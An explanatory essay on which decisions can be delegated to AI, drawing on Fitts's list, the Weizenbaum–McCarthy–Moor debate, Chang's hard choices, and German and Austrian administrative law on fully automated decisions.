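# Which tasks can safely be handed to AI: capability, judgement, creativity and accountability

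## What separates capability from judgement, creativity and accountability

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a computer system a task and the authority to carry it out. Public authorities, hospitals and companies have to decide which tasks a system may do alone, which it may only prepare for a person, and which only people should do. One common proposal is to give AI the tasks that need only capability and leave people those that need judgement, creativity or accountability, meaning somebody who answers for the result. Whether this works depends largely on what these four terms mean, and in everyday use they overlap. A manager who says that a task "needs judgement" may mean that software gets it wrong, or that a client could fairly complain if no person had looked at the case.

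### Four tasks in one office

Suppose a town office awards small grants to local clubs. In one day, its staff calculate the fee for an application, draft a letter asking a club for a missing document, choose which of two deserving clubs gets the last grant of the year, and sign the refusal to the other.

The fee comes from a table adopted by the town council. The table is a rule, meaning a provision that fixes the outcome in advance, as a speed limit does. The clerk needs only capability, which is the ability to produce a correct or useful result on a task whose goal is already fixed. The task also has high verifiability, meaning somebody can check the result easily and reliably once it exists. It has high reversibility too, because the office can undo a mistake by refunding the difference.

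The letter has a fixed goal too, although many different letters would meet it. Its particular danger is fluency, because a letter can read as competent without being right. A courteous, well-organised letter can ask for the wrong document, and a supervisor who reads only the letter will not notice. Fresh wording does not make the letter creative either. Creativity means producing something both new and valuable, and it includes choosing which problem is worth working on. A staff member who notices that clubs in the poorest district never apply, and devises a way to reach them, is doing creative work.

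An official has one grant left and must choose between two clubs. The scheme requires a club to be "of benefit to the community". This is a standard, which means that somebody has to assess whether each case meets it, as with an instruction to "drive reasonably". Both clubs meet it, since one teaches forty children to swim and the other gives a dozen isolated pensioners a reason to leave the house. Judgement is deciding what matters in a particular case, and how much, when no rule settles it. The official has a margin of assessment in deciding whether a club counts as a benefit at all, which is a freedom in applying a vague legal term to the facts that courts can review only in part. The official also has discretion, the legal freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes, when picking one of the two eligible clubs. Discretion only permits the official to choose, so an official who tosses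 a coin has discretion but does not exercise judgement.

A printer could sign the refusal. The signature matters because it identifies who is accountable: who must give reasons to the disappointed club and bear the consequences if the decision was wrong. If a refusal takes effect without a person having considered the case, the decision is fully automated. If a system proposes the refusal and an official must confirm it before it takes effect, the arrangement is human approval. The signature may still put the blame on the wrong person. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which the person at the end of an automated process takes the blame for failures of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash.

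### Whether a system can do a task, and whether it may

The proposal to keep judgement, creativity and accountability with people treats two questions as one. The first is whether an AI system can do the task well, which tests can answer, though the answer changes with each new model. The second is whether the system is allowed to do it, which depends on law and on what people value.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) separates capability from authority by imagining a "perfect AI" that executes any task flawlessly once somebody has specified the goal. By stipulation, this AI has no rightful authority to decide which purposes should govern, whose interests should count or who must answer for the result. The thought experiment makes plain that better execution would not supply such authority, though it cannot prove that machines lack it. In the grants office, a perfect system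 could forecast exactly how many children would learn to swim and how many pensioners would feel less lonely, but the town would still have to decide which mattered more. Conversely, a law may allow full automation of a task that the available software does badly.

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, argued that people should keep some tasks "for reasons beyond capability alone". They then surveyed an online panel in the United States about 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. Respondents chose among four degrees of delegation: a person works alone, a person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and asks for confirmation, or the AI does everything. Across 992 usable answers, no task's average rating favoured full automation, and the most popular choice was for a person to lead with AI help.

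Respondents' trust in the system correlated most strongly with their willingness to delegate. They were less willing to delegate tasks they thought creative, though the correlation was modest (about −0.2 to −0.3). Whether "someone needs to be held accountable" for mistakes had no statistically significant correlation with their choice. Each task had only about ten respondents, five for each of two versions of the questionnaire, and agreement among them was low, so the study is weak evidence about any single task. It does suggest that people asked how much to delegate think first about whether the machine can do the task, and that a public authority cannot infer from such preferences who ought to answer for a decision.

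### Fitts's list and the changing answer to "can it?"

The best-known attempt to divide work by ability is a list of eleven statements about what people and the machines of the day each did better. It appeared in a 1951 report on the future of air traffic control in the United States, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list, and a shortened version follows.

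| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
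| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Judgement is thus on the human side of the oldest list in the field, but Fitts and his colleagues meant something narrower by it than weighing swimmers against pensioners. They meant an experienced controller's ability to draw on memories of similar emergencies when facing an unfamiliar one. A later machine might acquire that ability, and they conceded that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

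By 2015, opinion had shifted on half of the abilities in the human column. De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 people in 103 countries about the eleven statements. Respondents placed machines ahead of humans in detection, perception and long-term memory. The surveys recorded beliefs about machines, not measured performance, and they predate the language models of the 2020s.

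Besides its age, critics object that the list leaves out social values, the organisation around the task, and the possibility that people and machines do a job equally well or equally badly. Some reject the whole exercise, arguing that automating one part of a job changes what the remaining people are good and bad at. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people hand over functions that machines perform better. They offer it as an explanation of decisions engineers have already made, not as a guide to new ones. So even a successful defence of Fitts's list leaves open whether a machine may make decisions because it performs better.

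Anyone applying such a list in late 2026 is dealing with much more capable AI than most earlier discussions assumed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes a model the company has since replaced, says the model can handle online forms, customer records, calendars, research summaries, and software installation and testing. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Other systems have proved long-open theorems in mathematics. Such models can easily handle the fee and the letter, and they can also write a persuasive comparison of the two clubs. They may have improved less, however, at tasks whose correctness is hard to verify, such as choosing between the clubs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* documents a clear speed-up that seems to begin with the "reasoning" models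 of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, but cautions that it may not extend to such tasks.

### The IBM sentence

A computer "must never make a management decision" because it "can never be held accountable", according to a sentence that circulates widely online and is usually credited to a 1979 IBM training manual. The sentence bases permission on accountability and doesn't mention ability.

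The evidence for that origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the photograph of the page to a February 2017 Twitter post, whose author said the page came from internal IBM training in 1979. The poster later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing also asked IBM's corporate archives about the page, and an archivist replied that several searches had failed to find it. The failed searches are only weak evidence against an IBM origin, since the company's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

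An article on IBM's own website, *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), now opens with the sentence and credits it to "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but gives no further source, so it doesn't confirm where the sentence came from. A thread called *IBM* on the discussion forum Metabunk reproduces text that people have made out through the paper of the photographed sheet. In this text, the computer has whatever authority its social environment allows, a responsibility to perform as programmed, and accountability of "none whatsoever". One participant thought so much incidental detail was more likely in a real training document than in a hoax, which is reasonable but still a guess. The page is probably genuine, but there is only one person's word for its date and setting, and nothing indicates that it ever stated company policy.

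The sentence's conclusion follows only if whoever answers for a decision must also make it. A participant in the same Metabunk thread denied this, arguing that whoever delegates authority to the tool is accountable for what it does. That seems right for the fee, since the council answers for its fee table whether a clerk or a computer reads it. The sentence therefore establishes at most that somebody has to answer for a decision, and a further argument is needed to show why, in some cases, that person also has to make it.

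### "Not yet" and "never"

An organisation can have two different reasons for keeping a task with people. The AI system may be unproven at the task, in which case good test results should eventually change the decision. Or the task may involve a decision that needs a person however capable the system is, so test results would not change who does it.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School found both reasons in American public opinion. Their abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), distinguishes performance-based concerns, which fade as a technology improves, from principle-based objections, which persist regardless of capability. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they asked 2,357 adults to rate occupations from a set of 940, first with present-day AI in mind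 and then imagining an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations, but did not change for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. The survey cannot establish whether people's objections are sound, and respondents who merely imagine a superior system may react differently to a real one. Still, these three occupations involve care, emotional work and spiritual leadership, which suggests that people can answer "never" for reasons other than accountability.

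Accountability is the usual reason for limiting which public decisions are handed to AI. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe a "non-delegable core" of decisions that a state cannot legitimately hand to an algorithm: those that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or call for moral judgement that nobody can fully specify beforehand. They argue that a person must take part in making these decisions, because no one is accountable when a chain of authorisation ends in a machine. Their argument leaves open how good the machine's decisions might be, whereas the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had based his on computers' lack of compassion and wisdom.

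Engin and colleagues also answer a more careful version of the Metabunk thread's objection that decisions under human-made rules are human decisions. They reply that the people who wrote the rules could not foresee these cases, so writing the rules does not make the decisions theirs. This supplies the step missing from the IBM sentence, but only for cases that no rule settles, so it applies to the last grant and not to the fee. Another objection is that software can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. Engin and colleagues accept this, but answer that these advantages improve what a system does without changing who answers for it. Their reply is strong if accountability requires a person to be present when the decision is made, but it will not convince someone who thinks that a council can answer for a choice it never saw.

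"Never" here means "however capable the system becomes", but legislators remain free to change who is accountable. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that future institutions may allocate responsibilities differently, so the case for human accountability does not assume permanent human authority over every AI activity.

Judgement can fall under either reason. If the town is worried that software would weigh the two clubs badly, it can compare the software's choices with those of experienced officials over a few hundred old cases, and change its mind. That comparison won't help if the town wants the weighing done by someone whom residents can question and the council can dismiss. Creativity divides in a similar way. Lubars and Tan class it as part of a task's difficulty, which makes it a "not yet" matter, but they also mention the aspiring writer who would get little satisfaction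 from a machine's novel, however good it was. In the office, a system might well propose the scheme for the poorest district, but the council has to answer for adopting it, because that commits public money to one problem ahead of others.

Organisations often don't state their reason. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) says it is still unclear which consequential decisions the companies building the most advanced AI commit to leaving to humans. It adds that formal authorisation may not guarantee that a human made the decision, and that this risk grows with automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. One remedy it suggests is to plant flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many the responsible staff reject.

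## The dispute over whether some decisions should never be given to computers

Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is the best-known argument that some decisions should never be given to computers. Weizenbaum, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out keywords in what a person typed and often returned the sentence as a question. With a script called DOCTOR, it parodied a psychotherapist. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum was alarmed when people quickly became emotionally involved with the program and addressed it in intimate terms.

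A single case makes it easier to test his argument and the replies to it. Suppose a parole board must decide whether to release a man who has served nine years of a fourteen-year sentence for armed robbery. A program estimates an 18% chance that he will commit another violent offence within three years. He has a job offer and tells the board he regrets the crime. The shopkeeper he robbed is afraid of him and still lives in the town he would return to.

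### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is computation that somebody can ultimately program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which can include emotions and other things outside mathematics. In the parole case, working out whether the man has served his minimum term is deciding, and so is turning his history into a figure of 18%. The board is choosing when it weighs a shopkeeper's fear against five years of the man's life to judge whether 18% is low enough.

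In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He objected because a computer gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world than a human does, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours over "a certain range of human affairs", which includes the work of judges and therapists. A board member listening to the prisoner's regret has at some time been sorry, or pretended to be, and knows from experience how the two differ.

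Weizenbaum draws two conclusions from this in a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*. The first is that a computer may sometimes get the answer right, but only on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". The second is that people "do not now have any ways of making computers wise", and so ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The second conclusion applies only until computers can be made wise. The first would rule out handing over such decisions permanently, but it needs a proof that a computer's different experience must always yield unacceptable grounds. Weizenbaum asserted this more than he proved it.

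He also named two sorts of computer use that people should avoid or approach with the utmost caution. He called the first sort obscene, meaning that the mere thought of them should cause "feelings of disgust in every civilized person", in words Downes quotes. His example was a proposal to couple an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, and he put in the same class any project to replace a human function that involves respect, understanding and love between people. The second sort were uses with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, especially where they meet no pressing need. His example was automatic speech recognition, partly because he expected governments to use it to listen in on telephones. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions he wanted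 to keep from computers. It also gives his further reason that large AI programs are incomprehensible, so even someone who knows how a chess computer works may not know why it made a particular move.

### What judges know

John McCarthy, who headed the AI laboratory at Stanford, did not believe that any decisions should be reserved for people. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy once asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself a "monstrous obscenity" (quoted in Moor, 1979, *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*).

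McCarthy criticized the book as moralistic and incoherent in his review. Much of the quarrel that followed concerned politics and manners, but two exchanges bear on the parole board. The first was about experience. In his *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy countered that people who can neither see nor hear experience the world very differently, yet develop views of it surprisingly like everyone else's. This weakens the idea that unusual experience must produce an alien mind. But it falls short of what McCarthy needed, because a person who is deaf and blind still gets hungry, depends on a family and fears pain. The example shows that human understanding survives the loss of two senses, but leaves open whether it could arise in something that never had a human life.

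The other exchange concerned therapy. McCarthy asked what could be wrong with a program that cured people, if its makers tested it for efficacy and side effects as doctors test a treatment. He considered work on a computer therapist premature, and asked how a graduate student could be sure of not committing an "obscenity". Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that the resulting picture of human beings would do too much harm to the whole culture. McCarthy replied that an operation that destroys part of someone's personality has not cured them.

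McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closer on this point than either admitted. If machine therapy changes how patients see themselves, researchers could in principle detect the change, and McCarthy's testing for side effects would have to include it. A fall in depression scores would not answer Weizenbaum's objection, but a long study of patients' self-image might. Researchers could likewise study how prisoners see themselves after learning that a program assessed their remorse. People can also treat others as objects. Weizenbaum himself complained of surgeons who come to see their patients as objects to cut and sew, and a parole board that clears forty files in an afternoon may treat prisoners no better.

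The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato took up McCarthy's question as it applies to law. In his 1977 law review article *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, he asked whether law can dictate a result even when the judge would personally prefer another, and proposed testing this by considering whether someone could program a computer to do the judge's work. The test raises a difficulty for Weizenbaum's point. If parole law fixed the answer, a programmer could write down everything the board needed. If it does not, the prisoner has good reason to want to know whether what the board members add from their own lives is wisdom or only personal inclination.

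### Moor's test of competence

The philosopher James Moor argued that how well a computer can perform a given intellectual activity is an empirical question, to be answered by gathering evidence. For most such activities, nobody knew in 1979 whether computers would ever match human beings. He therefore rejected the confidence of both the AI pioneers who expected machines to match the whole range of human mental abilities in the foreseeable future and the critics who said they never would.

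Moor held that the main evidence of competence is the record of past decisions and the justifications offered for them. When standards are clear, every decision is plainly right or wrong, so a bettor who keeps picking winning horses need not explain how. Justifications count for more when standards are fuzzy and at least some decisions are hard to classify. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can examine why each student got the grade they did.

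Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It applied more than 200 rules, each giving a conclusion to draw when certain conditions held, and it could tell the doctor which rules had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Because MYCIN did this without ever having had an infection, Moor thought it refuted the claim that an outsider to human life must decide badly. Outsiders may lack information, he argued, but a well-informed outsider can be competent. He also argued that Weizenbaum's word "bases" could mean either the computer's internal workings or the reasons it could give, and that Weizenbaum had not shown, in either sense, that people must always reject them.

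The parole decision involves both kinds of standard. The 18% forecast can be judged by a fairly clear one, since the board can follow a thousand released prisoners with that score and count how many reoffend. This record is incomplete, because the board never learns whether the prisoners it kept inside would have reoffended. The decision to release has a fuzzy standard, so on Moor's account it has to be judged by the reasons given for it.

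Moor's test has become harder to apply here than it was in 1979. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice. A language model can write equally thoughtful cases for releasing the man and for keeping him, and neither necessarily reflects how the model reached its answer. Berry notes that the chain of reasoning in systems like ChatGPT is often opaque. Moor held that if a machine performs well enough, there is in principle no need to look inside it. That works for the bettor. When the written reasons are themselves the performance being judged, an assessor also has to find out whether they affect the recommendation, for instance by changing a fact they rely on and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Researchers have since tried language models on court cases, which provides some of the evidence Moor asked for.

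Moor's approach protects the prisoner in another way, by warning against accepting "the computer says so" as a justification. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when the computer had only listed the 20% with the least seniority. A board that told the prisoner "the computer refused you" could be hiding a similar human decision, if the program only produced a percentage and an official had already decided that anyone above 15% stays in prison.

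A defender of Weizenbaum can grant that a machine might pass every test of this kind and still object. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that the trouble with computers' decisions is that they differ in nature from those of moral agents, not that they will be morally worse. People can say that somebody has wronged them only when a moral agent harms them. A good record could not answer this objection, because the objection does not depend on computers deciding badly. It is less certain how much the argument proves, since a prisoner whom a program unjustly keeps in prison can still hold that the board wronged him by using it.

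### The exception for basic goals and values

Moor treated competence as only the first step, because people might have reason to keep a decision even if a computer could make it competently. He considered three general prohibitions and rejected each. The first would keep computers from taking over decisions people want to make, such as which shoe to put on first, but if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives, the pleasure of deciding would not outweigh those lives. The second, on decisions that people make better than computers, seems right, yet some work is so dull or dangerous that a small loss of competence is worth accepting. The third, on decisions that people cannot override, sounds the safest, but Moor imagined a world in which computers drive far more safely than people and the accident rate soars whenever a passenger takes over. The same reasoning could support taking away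 a parole board's power to overrule a computer program, if the board's interventions reliably made matters worse.

Moor did rule out letting computers decide what our basic goals and values should be, or how to rank them. People judge every other decision by those goals, so if a computer changed them, people would have no further standard for checking the change. He thought this a small restriction, since people seldom revise such goals. He also held that a computer, not being a person, has no legal or moral responsibility for its decisions. People therefore have a continuing duty to ask how anyone has shown that the computer is competent, and why, given their values, it should decide instead of a person. His view of responsibility was similar to that of Weizenbaum, who had complained in 1972, in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, that "no human is any longer responsible" for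 the machine's output.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson doubts that anyone can enforce Moor's exception. In the abstract of *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she argues that computers cannot be kept from choosing values, because values are inseparable from computer decision-making. The parole program supports her argument. Somebody, or some training procedure, has to settle whether it predicts any new arrest or only violent crime, and how many people it may wrongly mark as dangerous for each one it correctly identifies. Those settings determine how much the prisoner's liberty counts against the shopkeeper's safety, even if everyone involved thinks of them as technical. If Johnson is right, Moor's exception extends to most decisions that matter.

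### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith recast Weizenbaum's distinction as one between reckoning and judgment. He defined reckoning as the skilled manipulation of representations, and agreed that computers, including the learning systems of his day, do it extremely well. He defined judgment as deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and fits the situation. Someone who judges cares whether their picture of a situation is true, and will give up their categories when the world does not fit them.

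Suppose the prisoner's file records that he missed three appointments with a psychologist, when in fact the prison cancelled them. A reckoning system counts the three absences and raises his score. A board member with judgement wonders why a man who attended everything else missed these, and phones the prison. Smith argued that neither the existing methods nor those then proposed would lead to a system that could do the same, though he did not claim that no artefact ever could. He worried that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would use it where judgement was needed, or lower their idea of judgement to match.

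Part of this can be tested in the way Moor proposed. An assessor can plant false entries in a hundred files and count how often the system queries them, and many current AI agents can at least look up a missing document or flag a contradiction. A system that reliably caught kinds of errors it hadn't been trained to find would show much of the behaviour Smith described. But that behaviour would be equally consistent with real concern for the truth and a very thorough imitation of it, so on this point Smith's argument leads to doubt about whether we could know that a machine judges. The planted errors are the more urgent test for the prisoner, but whether the system cares will also matter to anyone who agrees with Weizenbaum that the prisoner is owed the attention of someone who cares what happens to him.

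### Hard choices

All of these arguments depend on there being a right answer. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some choices have no best option, and in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) applies her work to AI. He first rejects two simpler ways to determine which decisions people should keep. He argues that high stakes are not enough to keep a decision with people, since AI systems already trade shares and drive cars. Nor is it enough that a decision is personal, because if there were a correct answer about which job suits someone, it would be absurd for them to ignore it merely because it was about them.

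He looks instead to the structure of the choice. Kozlovski argues that two options can be unequal even though neither is better. His example is a choice between careers as a musician and an accountant, but the argument also applies to parole. Suppose a parole board weighs liberty against safety and finds that neither release under supervision nor another year in prison with a course of treatment is better. Now improve release slightly, say by moving the supervising officer's office closer to the man's home. If the two original options were exactly equal, the improved release would have to be better than prison. Yet the board may find that a shorter bus ride does not settle the matter. If so, the original options were not equal, and neither was better. Chang says that such options are "on a par".

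When options are on a par, more analysis will not settle the choice, and tossing a coin treats them as equal when they are not. Chang proposes that a person commits to one of the values at stake, and that the commitment itself creates a reason to choose. Kozlovski grants that an algorithm that picks an option would be easy to write, but objects that whoever relies on it gives up the power to decide what sort of person or society they will be.

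A program's good record does not rebut this argument, because hard cases have no correct answers to score it against. A program that matched the board's decisions in its last five hundred hard cases would have copied the board's commitments without making any of its own. The argument can still be challenged, because one of the two options may in fact be better even if the board cannot tell which. In that case, the bus ride fails to settle the choice only because the board is so uncertain, and a better-informed system could help.

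A musician who turns down the accounting job lives with the result, but when a parole board commits to a choice, the prisoner and the shopkeeper bear the consequences. Kozlovski extends the idea of commitment to companies and whole societies, which seems to fit public decisions better. But a society can commit once, by passing a statute that ranks safety above liberty for certain crimes, and a program could then apply that ranking to every later case. It would probably do so more consistently than a board that commits anew each day and releases one of two very similar men. On this reading, the argument from hard choices reserves for people roughly what Moor reserved, the ranking of values. It leaves an individual decision to them only when the case raises a conflict that nobody has ranked, for example if the frightened shopkeeper is also the prisoner's father and the only person willing to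 give him a home.

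## Administrative law in Germany and Austria: automation and official discretion

A legislature can rank competing interests once and have a program apply the ranking to every later case. German and Austrian law determines whether public authorities may work this way. From 2017, Germany's general rule required people to make every decision involving discretion. In 2026 Austria's lower house and Bavaria's parliament passed laws without that restriction, and Germany's interior ministry drafted a federal law that would also loosen it.

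If sixty-five traders apply for forty pitches at a town's Christmas market, Germany's Trade Code allows the town, as organiser, to turn individual traders away for objectively justified reasons, especially a lack of space. That gives the town discretion to prefer experienced traders or unusual goods, or to draw lots. The Federal Administrative Court held in 1984 that newcomers must have some chance of getting a pitch within a foreseeable time, but it left towns a wide choice of criteria.

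The council of this town adopts a points scheme. A trader gets one point for each year of unbroken attendance, up to ten, and five points for producing locally. The thirty-six traders with the highest scores get a pitch, and newcomers draw lots for the other four. A local honey seller came nine years running, then missed last year's market because a fire had destroyed her stock. She lost her attendance points and now has five points, while the last of the thirty-six has nine. An official who read her application might think the fire should not count against her, but a program that adds up the points will refuse her.

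### Section 35a and its two conditions

The German parliament added section 35a to the federal Administrative Procedure Act in 2016, as part of a reform of tax procedure, and it took effect on 1 January 2017. It allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this for that kind of decision and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Towns follow their states' procedure acts, many of which contain the same rule or refer to it.

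Where that rule applies, the allocation of market pitches meets neither condition, because no law permits automating it and the town has discretion. The points scheme guides officials in using that discretion but doesn't remove it, since the Trade Code still allows the town to admit the honey seller. Software may therefore calculate the scores and draft the refusals, but an official has to decide.

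Lawmakers had a theoretical worry as well as a practical one, because German lawyers had traditionally understood an administrative decision as an expression of an official's will. They could therefore doubt whether a letter that no official had considered was a decision at all. Section 35a removed this doubt for simple cases. Parliament excluded decisions involving discretion or a margin of assessment because it thought these require a person to consider the individual case. It also required a legal provision permitting automation, so that somebody would first check whether the procedure was suitable.

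This test has an advantage, because a lawyer can usually tell from the wording of a statute whether officials have discretion, without testing any software. A better program does not change the answer, so in that respect section 35a is a "never" rule, though parliament can repeal it.

Whether the law gives officials a choice is nevertheless an imperfect guide to whether a decision needs judgement. An authority that "may" extend a deadline on request nearly always does so, yet section 35a requires an official to make even that routine decision. German courts fully review how officials apply most vague legal terms, so officials have no margin of assessment in applying them. One such term is "unreliable", which describes a trader whose business the authority must close. Somebody has to weigh what unpaid taxes and an old conviction suggest about the trader's future conduct, but the second condition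 of section 35a would not stop a statute from giving that decision to a program.

The same reform gave tax offices and social authorities a different test. Under section 155 of the Fiscal Code, a tax office may assess tax automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. A taxpayer gives such a reason by filling in a free-text field for matters the form does not cover. Tax offices also use risk-management systems to select returns for officials to examine, including some at random. Under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, the same test applies to benefits, and the authority must consider important facts that a claimant reports, even if the automatic procedure would have missed them.

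The volume of cases explains much of the difference. Tax offices handle tens of millions of similar returns each year, the law fixes most of the results, and a refund can correct many mistakes. But neither provision excludes discretion. Tax offices may even let software attach conditions to an assessment, normally a discretionary choice, if a general instruction from the finance ministry orders it. Germany has therefore had automated discretion since 2017, though on a small scale and fixed in advance.

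Section 35a applies according to the type of decision, so an official must decide all sixty-five applications. If the tax test applied to the market instead, software could decide most of them, and the honey seller's would go to a person only if she had mentioned the fire.

### Austria's "computer decisions"

Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act has been stricter than section 35a in one way, because an official must approve every written decision, including those that authorities produce by machine in large numbers. Without that approval the decision has no legal effect, unless a special statute provides otherwise. The constitution does not require this approval. The government's explanatory notes to the 2026 reform, published by Austria's parliament, trace that position to a 1987 Constitutional Court ruling on what were then called "computer decisions" (*Computerbescheide*).

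The Court found nothing unconstitutional in two statutory provisions on decisions issued with the help of computers. It held that the constitution does not require a decision to carry a signature or any other sign of which official approved it. Nor does the decision have to be traceable to a will that a particular person actually formed. The legislature may drop all of these requirements by statute, provided it remains clear which authority issued the decision.

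The Court was concerned with legal protection. Someone who challenges a decision challenges the procedure of a particular authority, so the decision must name that authority, and the authority must actually have caused it. The Court said it would be unconstitutional for another body to produce decisions by computer and issue them in an authority's name without the authority having prompted them. The authority that answers for a decision must therefore be able to exert a "determining influence" on the automated process.

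An earlier ruling, from 1980, explains how an authority can have such influence without seeing the individual case. The Court accepted that a computer's output can be traced to the authority's will if the competent official approves the printout, or if the authority approves a program that leaves the staff operating it nothing to decide. Staff could answer questions on the screen, as long as the rules determined every answer. In 2006 the Administrative Court added that the competent authority need not write the program itself, but that the authority, or a contractor acting for it, must enter all the relevant facts and control how the program applies the law to them.

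Austria's judges therefore distinguished between answering for a decision and making it, a distinction missing from the IBM sentence. Their test guarantees that the honey seller knows whom to sue, but not that anyone has thought about the fire. The 1980 reasoning also assumes that a program's results follow from rules somebody has approved, which is not true of software that learns from examples.

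### Austria's section 18a

On 23 September 2026 the Nationalrat, Austria's lower house, passed a new section 18a that lets authorities dispense with an official's approval. The government's bill, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert* (Österreichisches Parlament, June 2026), allows this in any matter that the highest competent authority designates by regulation. If that authority has not designated a matter, the authority handling it may designate it. The town council can be the highest authority for a town's own affairs. Decisions on legal remedies under Part IV of the act are excluded, and matters involving sensitive personal data, such as health data, face stricter requirements.

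A decision still counts as fully automated if an official started the process by typing in the data. The ordinary rule of human approval applies only if an official examines the software's entire draft before confirming it.

Each matter has to suit automation, given its facts, the legal questions it raises and the state of the technology. The obvious candidates are mass procedures that the law largely determines and that an authority can handle using documents or form entries. But the government writes in the explanatory notes that discretion and margins of assessment do not in themselves rule out automation. It cites legal scholars who think an authority may automate a discretionary decision if it can fix in advance, by regulation or internal decree, how it will use the discretion. Officials would work out the typical cases beforehand, and programmers would base the software on them.

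The bill turns the Court's "determining influence" into minimum conditions. The authority must be able to trace well enough, in technical terms, how the system works. A competent authority must run and document a test phase before the system goes into use. The authority must be able to keep a case out of the automated process or stop the process once it has begun, although at some point in each case stopping becomes technically impossible. It must also carry out continuing checks, which the notes describe as spot checks by officials, at a frequency that depends on the subject.

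These conditions are harder to meet with machine learning than with rule-based programs. The head of an authority can approve a rule-based program once, because its rules already settle the result of every future case. The government concedes that this reasoning does not simply apply to machine learning, whose results people often cannot follow or predict exactly. Factors not mentioned in the statute could influence a result without anyone noticing. An authority using such a system must therefore also be able to trace its training data, and only the test phase can show with enough certainty that the results follow the law and do not discriminate. The system must not normally keep changing how it reaches results while it is in use. When the law changes, the authority must adapt and retest the system and have an official approve it again.

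For learning systems, "sufficient" traceability means having the information needed for a well-founded forecast of the results, as far as current methods of explaining AI allow. This is a much weaker link to the authority's will than the one the Court described in 1980. If tests show that a system decides 98 cases in 100 as the authority wants, the authority can forecast the system's overall performance very well, but it has not willed the other two results and may not know which ones they are.

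The person affected gets several protections. Each decision must carry the authority's name and electronic signature, the date and a notice that the decision is fully automated. The authority must publish online which matters it handles this way, along with information about the automated decision-making, and may automate only cases that begin after publication. The explanatory notes also describe a plain-language summary enclosed with each decision, but the June bill does not require one.

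The most important protection is an objection called a *Vorstellung*, which lets any party write to the authority within two weeks and ask it to set the decision aside. The party need not give a reason. The decision then lapses retroactively, and a person must make the new one. The government chose this over relying on an ordinary appeal because an appellant must explain why the decision is unlawful, and wanting a person to decide does not show that it is. The objection also serves Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions.

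If an authority never designated the matter for automation, or left out the electronic signature, no valid decision exists. If it skipped the test phase or the checks, the decision is unlawful but still takes effect unless somebody objects in time. The authority or its superior can also cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months, preserving acquired rights as far as possible, and can change it in the party's favour at any time.

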